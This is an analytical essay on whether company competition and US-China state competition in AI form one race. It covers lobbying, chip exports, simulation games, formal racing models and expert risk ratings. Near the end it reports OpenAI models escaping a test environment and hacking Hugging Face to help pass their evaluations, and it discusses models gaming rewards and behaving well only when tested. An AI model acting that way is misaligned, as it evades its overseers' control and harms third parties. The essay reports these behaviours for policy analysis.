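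The third premise holds only within limits, because companies mostly pursue their own goals where governments let them. Nvidia lobbied hard to sell in China, but it had licenses for its direct sales there. Chinese developers apparently rented abroad the chips they couldn't import. Anthropic went furthest by refusing a direct demand, but Amodei still offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

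Nvidia gains by selling chips to China, so its differences with the US government go beyond a quarrel between teammates over how to win or who gets the credit. The US Army and Navy had that kind of quarrel in the Second World War, when they argued bitterly over how to attack Japan, but neither could have gained by selling ships to Japan. Because Nvidia profits from equipping the other side, its aim differs from the government's, even though Huang sincerely believes that the sales help his country.

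By this standard, Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is weaker evidence of separate races than the chip dispute, although it was much more bitter. Anthropic wanted China to have fewer chips and wanted the American armed forces to use Claude for nearly everything. It disagreed with Hegseth about only two uses.

Governments usually prevail when they insist. The United States can close a market with a license requirement, and China can stop a shipment at the border. When Google let its contract for the Pentagon's Maven project lapse after employees protested in 2018, the Pentagon carried on with other companies. But a government that has to insist is overriding a company that wants something else, so its success shows greater power rather than shared aims. Governments also go long periods without insisting because their own officials disagree, and companies then do much as they like.

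A bigger weakness in the argument is that none of these disputes was about how fast to build more capable models. They were about who could buy chips, where a model could run and what soldiers could do with it. Two competitors might disagree about all of that and still agree on going as fast as possible. The White House's refusal to back pacing after the heads of leading companies had called for it is more relevant, though in that case the government wanted to keep going.

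The United States has not tested how far it can force a frontier developer to work for it. Hegseth could drop Claude because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If only one company had a model the Pentagon considered essential, he would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act, and a court would have had to decide whether a developer can refuse.

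## How company and government competition drive each other

Companies and governments can disagree about chip sales and military contracts and still push each other to move faster. Companies point to China when they want lighter rules or public money, and governments treat their companies' newest models as a sign of how the country is doing. If these links are strong enough, neither competition could slow down much while the other continued, so it would matter less that companies and governments want different things.

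### Citing China to avoid regulation

American technology companies were arguing well before ChatGPT that regulation would help their Chinese competitors. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), included the response that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opponents made the same case against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

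Investors and companies then applied the argument to frontier AI. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The next year, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every proposal, including a proposal to loosen copyright limits on training data. Looser copyright rules would help Anthropic and Google as much as OpenAI, which may be why companies that compete hard for customers make much the same arguments to Washington.

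Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country should drop its safety rules, win the race, and fix any problems afterward. He objects that the resulting lead doesn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Scores like these understate how many months apart the models are, but even a seven-month lead is short compared with the time it can take to pass a safety law.

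Witnesses in Congress have also cited China as an example of regulation to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautioning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." This argument doesn't fit well with the warning that American regulation would hand China the lead. If China regulates AI so heavily that Americans should avoid its example, moderate American rules wouldn't obviously put China ahead.

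It is hard to tell how often the China argument changes anyone's mind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

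The White House has been more receptive. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Ferguson recounts that Trump postponed it at the last moment, saying that America was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way." The weaker version Trump signed on June 2 asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

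Trump's reason was that the United States was ahead. In January 2025 David Sacks had given nearly the opposite reason, saying that DeepSeek's R1 showed the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI. If officials reach the same conclusion whether the lead is large or small, the size of the lead probably doesn't decide it.

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose rules that it says would help China. But some people who cite competition with China are sincere, and not all of them oppose regulation. Anthropic, for example, urged the United States in May 2026 to "lock in a 12-24 month lead," and it also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

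### Race talk heard in Beijing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how statements by American companies could worsen the security dilemma between the United States and China. The companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, perhaps irreversibly. Chinese leaders can read this too, and if they believe it, they have to catch up or stop the Americans.

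Werner's main evidence that China is speeding up is a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, announced in May 2024. I don't think American rhetoric explains much of that spending. The fund was China's third in a decade, and it came 19 months after the United States began cutting China off from the best chips, which gave China enough reason to invest in making its own.

There is a little more evidence that race talk weakens people in China who want caution. The American AI Action Plan came out a few days before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, which Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, relayed to Transformer. A similar effect is plausible in Washington,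 where conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

A claim about what a rival country is doing can also become a proposal to do the same at home. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start its own "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

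### What governments give companies

Military contracts are the most visible kind of support. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale AI, which prepares training data, got a $249 million deal in 2022. Both had pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. These sums matter less to a frontier developer, and Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement.

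Land, electricity and freedom from regulation are worth more to such a company. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI law that asked for faster federal permits for data centers and rules letting developers generate their own power on site. It also asked Congress to create no new AI regulator and to stop states from regulating AI development, citing the national strategy of "global AI dominance." These benefits go to competing companies, so if officials approve a data center quickly to beat China, they also help OpenAI against Anthropic, or the reverse.

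Companies, in turn, have become more willing to do military and national security work. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024 to allow military use, Meta offered its Llama models to national security agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The officials deciding what it would take to beat China also had close ties to companies that stood to gain from their decisions. Sacks had invested in xAI and Palantir, and two other senior White House technology advisers came from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI.

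A company can bring new governments into the AI race. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own data centers, data and workers. The AI Now Institute interprets this as a way for Nvidia to find customers besides the big American cloud companies. European governments have taken up the idea. The European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each, and President Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for France. Much of the hardware will presumably come from Nvidia.

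### Releases that count for a country

DeepSeek's R1 was the first model to make many people revise their view of a whole country. Anthropic's Mythos may have done the same in 2026. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that people use for firewalls because of its reputation for security. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to Mythos so they could repair their systems. Ferguson suspects this was also a show of strength aimed at Anthropic's competitors, but thinks Mythos mattered much more to the superpowers, because for at least six months the United States would have such a model and China would not.

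Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, but a Chinese official planning for a cyberattack could not safely assume that the dispute would keep the model out of the American government's hands. Beijing therefore has to treat a private American company's capability as available to the American government, even when the two are in conflict.

American companies that race each other may also be speeding up China's progress. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Werner points out that Meta's open-weight models gave Chinese developers a foundation to build on, and that the most valuable thing left to steal is the file of weights. A thief who copied it would get the result of an enormous training run without needing the chips to repeat it. Such a theft would also give Washington a reason to supervise the companies' security, involving it further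 in their business.

### Growth that depends on AI investment

Governments would have a reason to want fast AI development even if they had no foreign rival. Ferguson considers estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, with a growing share of it borrowed. A 10% return on $9 trillion would require $900 billion in annual profit, which he thinks implies about $2.7 trillion in revenue. That is about 25 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, which was roughly $105 billion. The cloud companies have other customers, but the gap is still very large.

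If investors lost confidence, Americans would lose money too, because so much of their wealth is in technology shares. Ferguson thinks this could cause a recession. A president who wants to avoid a recession has reason to dislike anything that might frighten investors, as the executives' calls for slower development seem to have done in September 2026.

This stake in AI's growth doesn't depend on a race, because data centers can earn money by running existing models for more customers even if new models improve more slowly. Slower progress might even reduce the risk of a crash if companies stopped borrowing to keep up with each other. Politicians also have voters who don't want the data centers. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needs regulation.

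### How far Beijing directs Chinese companies

The case for one race would be simplest if Chinese companies always did what the government told them, and Beijing can make them obey on points it cares about. It controls which chips they import, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. It can also redirect a whole industry. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whose research Abiri cites, argues that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to steer big technology companies toward fields such as AI and driverless cars. Beijing can also use state money, and the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment.

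None of this amounts to a state-run frontier program. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state attempt at AGI would need. The five-year plan from March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Meanwhile, Chinese companies compete with one another and rent foreign chips that the government would prefer they not use.

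Beijing sometimes adjusts its rules to suit the companies. A 2023 draft regulation on generative AI would have required every service to get a license in advance and held developers to a standard of accuracy that no model could meet. The final version dropped both requirements but kept security assessments, the filing of algorithms with the state and a duty to respect "core socialist values." Abiri sees this dynamic as similar to the one in Washington but not identical, because President Xi had been calling since 2018 for China to take the lead in core AI technologies.

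But he also warns that outsiders can't watch Chinese officials deliberate, so they have to guess their motives from speeches and successive drafts. The officials who relaxed the regulation may have been thinking about the United States, growth or the companies' complaints. As far as outsiders can tell, Alibaba is a private company that usually doesn't receive direct orders but couldn't refuse one.

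### Intelligence Rising, a simulated race

Role-playing games let people act out how company and state races might merge, since nobody can rerun history to see how often they do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total.

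In the basic game, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. Each turn covers two years. Every team picks two policy actions, which can be almost anything from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using judgment, dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll determines whether it is safe.

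Three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, ran the games. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43. For the study, a fourth author who had never run a game gave each facilitator his own old forms and asked him to write down independently what he had learned. The three then grouped their notes into themes. They describe three kinds of race:

- Companies race one another while governments largely leave them alone.
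- Governments race through companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them.
- Governments race each other directly, which often requires them to nationalize a company first.

Players raced through companies in most games, but in what the facilitators call "a large minority," states raced each other directly. The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one team, and their players often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they wanted favors in return and deceived it much more often. The facilitators list the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in all the games. Sometimes one bloc led in research and the other in hacking, and a theft in the last turn could put the trailing bloc ahead.

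In the games, companies talked to governments about safety and then cut corners near the end. The facilitators offered the winning team in almost every game a chance to delay its most powerful system. Immediate safety concerns never led a team to accept, even though at least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or were training to. But no lives were at stake, and players may have seen a delay near the end of a game as a way to lose.

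Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. They relied on the memories of three people who had also designed the game and written the paper, and who had compared notes for years. They give no exact counts for the three kinds of race. They also built some of the result into the rules, because companies in the game race ahead unless governments act.

The game also had only two companies, one American and one Chinese, so the company race and the state race had the same two sides and nobody could tell them apart. A game with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as separate teams might have gone differently. The facilitators regret that start-ups had no role in the larger story. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so when they treated China and Tencent as one, they were showing what educated Westerners expect of Chinese companies, which may not be how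 those companies behave.

I take the games as evidence that people playing these roles naturally turn to racing through companies, but not as a measure of how likely such racing is in reality.

### Ferguson's two races

In a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, Ferguson examines how closely the company race and the state race are connected. His summary calls them "two unfettered races." He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a large new market that no regulator can control, and the superpowers to the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis.

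In his summary, he expects calmer relations between Washington and Beijing to improve the companies' behavior, but he never explains how. The most plausible explanation is regulation. The president cited China when he postponed even a voluntary review. An agreement with China would remove that excuse, and the government could then restrain the companies.

Ferguson, however, proposes a separate remedy for each race. He says the companies should make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments should negotiate arms control. He doesn't say that either agreement has to wait for the other. These proposals fit two races that affect each other, so they support the idea of a single race less than his summary suggests.

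### A national project

Governments could fully combine the two races by merging their AI companies into a single national project that the state owns or directs. Hadshar and Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect less racing among Western developers because only one would be left. But they doubt the reduction would be large, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could also reduce racing among separate companies. A merger would also end any competition among the companies to look safer than their rivals.

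The effect on China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a country with a bigger lead has less need to hurry, so pooling all the West's chips could reduce racing. For example, if American companies are seven months ahead and pooling adds three more, the merged project could spend up to ten months on testing without falling behind. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and gained five months, the lead would shrink to five months, down from seven before the merger.

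Other effects could also reduce the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Its weights would be harder to steal, but China would try harder to steal them. Politicians who had created a project to beat China would also find it hard to pause it when a pause would be most useful. Hadshar and Davidson say the overall effect on racing with China is unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would make it worse.

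They worry most that a national project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct or offer the public something better, and it would be much closer to the president than any one of several companies. A small group inside it might keep the best systems for itself, or secretly build AI loyal only to the group, with few independent experts able to notice. They think this would make a coup easier, and tentatively conclude that a national project would do more harm than good. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

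Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that nationalization solved the coordination problem most effectively in their games, especially alongside an international agreement. American teams rarely chose to nationalize. They usually formed partnerships in which the company kept the final decision on releasing the most powerful AI while the government protected it by force. A real American project might turn out the same way, leaving Washington responsible for something it didn't fully control.

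### The argument for one race

The case for a single race has four steps:

1. The state race speeds up the company race.
2. The company race speeds up the state race.
3. Neither would continue at anything like its present speed without the other.
4. Two contests that depend on each other this much are one race.

The evidence for the first step is good on regulation and permits. The White House weakened its review of new models because of China, and it wants data centers built faster for the same reason. It is much less clear that Chinese competition makes OpenAI or Anthropic train models faster, since customers and investors already give them ample reason to.

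The second step is stronger because governments compete using models that companies build, and R1 and Mythos changed what officials believed about the balance between the two countries. Leaks and imitation strengthen the link further, because they turn one American company's progress into progress for China.

The third step is the weakest of the factual claims. Governments need the companies' technology, but they don't need the companies to race each other. A national project would end the race among American companies, and Hadshar and Davidson think it would probably intensify the race with China. Conversely, a settlement with China might bring stricter regulation, but Anthropic would still have to compete with OpenAI for customers.

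The fourth step is wrong even if the others are right, because two contests can intensify each other and still have different competitors and different prizes. A close election sells newspapers, and excited coverage makes the campaign fiercer, but the newspapers are still competing for readers and the parties for votes. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar point in *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk. He listed the "races" of the time, including competition for researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military applications, and called them "many different competitions." More recently, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he objected that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win," and that the American story of a race for dominance doesn't match how China describes its own aims.

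The distinction between the state race and the company race matters in practice because different people can break different links between them. This holds even if, as a defender of the one-race view could argue, each race always revives the other and anyone who wants to slow down has to deal with both. Congress could refuse to accept China as a reason for leaving companies unregulated, as the Senate did in 2025, without Beijing's permission. American companies could weaken another link without a treaty by making their models' weights harder to steal. Only the fear of what the other government might do with a lead requires both governments to act.

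## Which dangers come from which race

Competition for customers and for military advantage can both tempt people to skip safety work. How much they skip depends partly on how close the competitors are and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice that researchers still use as a starting point.

### The Armstrong model

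Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

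Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − d. It would then expect a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e.

The leader therefore loses its place if it chooses more safety than d/e, and choosing less would only add risk. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of d/e and 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

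Two companies that are mild rivals might have d = 0.2 and e = 0.4. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.6. That is better than the 0.48 it would expect if the leader won (0.6 × 0.8), so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would have to drop to 0.3 to win, which is the same as it would expect from losing (0.6 × 0.5). The follower would gain nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stay at 0.5.

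Now suppose the competitors are two hostile states with the same gap between them, and e = 1. The follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will overtake if it can do so with any safety at all. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to prevent this.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
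| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, two hostile states with a gap of 0.5 are as safe as two mild rivals with a gap of 0.2, so a larger lead can offset hostility. Americans who want to widen the lead over China often make a similar argument. But nobody in the model has to do anything to get the lead. A real government that tries to widen its lead may have to hurry, and its rival may hurry in response.

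The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of d. The model also assumes one winner, teams that are all equally hostile to one another, and that every precaution slows a team down. The last assumption is too pessimistic for companies, since some safety work also makes a product better, as training on people's judgments did for ChatGPT.

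It seems reasonable to assign companies a lower enmity than hostile states. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first may not be worth much and a disaster could wreck the economy the company depends on. A government also depends on its economy, but this may matter little if it expects a winning rival to conquer it.

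### More teams and more information

The two races also differ in the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues consider a case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew how much money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be.

Let n be the number of teams, and let capabilities vary between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The extra risk costs it ε/n, because its own safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance at

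s = µ/(e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1, two hostile states with an enmity of 1 would choose a safety of 0.5. Three companies with an enmity of 0.4 would choose 0.83, but five such companies would also choose 0.5. So a crowded race between companies can be as dangerous as a race between two hostile states, even if the companies don't much mind losing to each other.

Knowing more about rivals can make the danger worse. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams choose complete safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability. If they know everyone's capability, the chance of disaster averages 42%, because the leader often sees that its lead is small and cuts safety to keep it. Publishing rankings of AI models could therefore increase the danger, as could governments testing each other's models.

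In a later model of races between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that information can either raise or lower risk. States take more risks when they discover they are close, but can take fewer when they discover they are far apart. The paper also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. That would make a contest for military dominance more dangerous than one for customers, who can split their business among several companies. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) among those in which competition between states can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

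### When a disaster would hit everyone

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team has reason to fear its own carelessness, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of catastrophe has no effect on the decision whether to go first. Suppose two developers could each build a system with a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone would lose D. A developer that goes first wins a prize V but expects to lose 0.1D. If it holds back, its rival builds an equally dangerous system, so it still expects to lose 0.1D. Going first is therefore better by V, however large D is.

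This assumes that holding back doesn't reduce the risk. If one developer's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the advantage of going first would be V − 0.01D, which is negative when D is more than 100 times V. But an official who believes that China will build superintelligence regardless, and a founder who believes the same of OpenAI, can both conclude that the size of the danger is no reason to stop.

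In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, found something similar in a model of companies. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

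There is also a critical number of companies above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a company, yet the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of extinction while spending billions on the technology.

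If every company gets more chips or money, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources also make it safer if there are fewer companies than the critical number, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster, but more dangerous if there are more. Export controls that leave a country's developers short of chips could therefore make those developers less careful, if there are only a few of them. However, this is a model of companies and may not describe how governments respond.

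### People in a simulated race

These models predict what competitors would do if they calculated correctly. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, real people had strong financial reasons to choose unsafe development over slower, safe development. In each round, two players each earned 1 if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The prize for finishing ahead was 100, several times what a player could expect to earn from all the rounds combined.

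A setback could wipe out the earnings only of players who won or tied, so a reckless player who lost the race did not face this risk.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a version of this model, which predicts unsafe choices 99.2% of the time when the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and only 1.9% when it is 90%. Real players, by contrast, chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds, and about as often at a 90% maximum as at 60%. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen it somewhat more often.

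A player's willingness to gamble, measured separately beforehand, didn't predict unsafe choices either, but players who began with unsafe development tended to choose it again.

If companies and governments copy a rival's risk-taking, as the players tended to, the rival's visible carelessness may influence them more than the size of the danger. But every player in the experiment represented a company, and the players' choices couldn't harm anyone outside the game. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would take more risks for a country than for a company, or whether they would be more careful if strangers bore the damage.

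### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game and compared 60 sets of moves from each with those of 340 people. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its moves followed a different pattern from people's.

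The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33% unsafe) than when it was leading (20%), as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk-taking. But when the researchers told it that its company's executive liked taking risks, it took more risks when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding more players had no consistent effect across the models.

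Language models may also understand the game poorly. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended partly on which letter meant safe. The results are therefore a better guide to the pitfalls of simulating races with language models than to what companies or governments will do.

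### What experts fear from competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave competition a severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions.

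With practical precautions, the experts' estimate for competition fell below 10%. Five other risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and inequality and unemployment. So the experts seem to regard competition as one of the more manageable dangers.

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an expert thinking of a war and one thinking of a stock market crash may have given the same rating. The definition of competition also covered both AI developers and "state-like actors," so the ratings don't show which race worried the experts more.

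### Dangers of the company race

The company race mainly encourages hurried testing, early release and weak security. A company that ends its tests early is most likely to miss rare faults. Good security costs money and slows researchers down, for example by limiting who can copy a model's weights. If security fails, others may bear much of the damage.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the models had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and that researchers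 had warned of such incidents for years while others dismissed the danger as hypothetical.

This was a company danger in that one company's precautions failed and another company suffered. No government had asked for the models or the test. It is less clear that competition was to blame. The models escaped during testing, which a careful developer is supposed to do before a release, and a company with no rivals could also have built too weak a test environment. Competition may have made the mistake more likely by pushing OpenAI to build such capable models before it knew how to contain them, but the incident alone doesn't prove this.

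### Dangers of the state race

The state race encourages secrecy, because an enemy that knows about a weapon can prepare for it. In the Armstrong model, ignorance of a rival's capability made both teams safer, but the model doesn't include war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that existing tests measure them badly. Two governments might therefore both go to war expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

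Armed forces also have reason to hurry, because a force that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't. The same pressure could push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that people will stay in control of nuclear launches. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it. An enemy could also manipulate a military AI system, and officials with only minutes to decide might trust it anyway.

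A government that fears losing the race might also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They might begin with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and go as far as bombing its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, since no state would gain from trying to dominate if its rivals were sure to stop it.

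The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if states can recognize the bid in time to stop it. A training run for superintelligence might look much like one for an ordinary product, and satellites can't photograph a better training method. The threat could also backfire, since a leader in the race that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its work or try to finish sooner.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. The United States or China also seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.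 The race also raises the stakes in the existing dispute between China and the United States over the status of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, which are supposed to survive a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence that tried this. Even if he is right, a government that wasn't sure of it might fire its missiles early in a crisis to avoid losing them.

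Repression is another danger that comes mainly from governments, because they have police and prisons. An AI that helps an intelligence agency read foreign messages can also help it read those of the country's own citizens. China's civilian AI program includes supervision of online activity, and Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Competition with a foreign rival gives officials a justification for such uses, and a national project could concentrate the power to carry them out. Ending the race between states would remove that justification, but a government that fears its own citizens would still want these tools.

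### Loss of control can come from either race

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behavior that approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. These systems can also often detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not continue afterward. A company in a hurry could release such a model, or use it to build the next one, before anyone understood what goals its training had produced.

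A state could lose control of its AI for the same reasons, and the race between states adds another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders will want AI that increases their country's power, and that states whose systems seek power less are likely to lose influence to other states. Competition would then favor power-seeking, which makes an AI system hard to control. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Not all such systems would be superintelligent, and experts disagree about how likely a disaster is.

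The first serious loss of control will probably happen at a company, because companies build nearly all frontier models. A state might make the loss worse by keeping its early signs secret. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened at a military laboratory, the public might never have heard about it.

### Where the sorting fails

Each danger has a main source, but the other race can usually cause it too.

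| Danger | Main source | How the other race contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried testing and early release | Companies | Armed forces adopt unfinished systems, and officials weaken reviews to stay ahead |
| Weak security | Companies | Foreign governments try to steal the weights |
| Secrecy | Governments | Companies hide methods from competitors and failures from the public |
| Military haste | Governments | Companies compete to supply the armed forces |
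| Preventive attack or sabotage | Governments | A company's sudden progress alarms a foreign government |
| Repression | Governments | Companies sell the tools |
| Loss of control | Either | Each race pushes the other to go faster |

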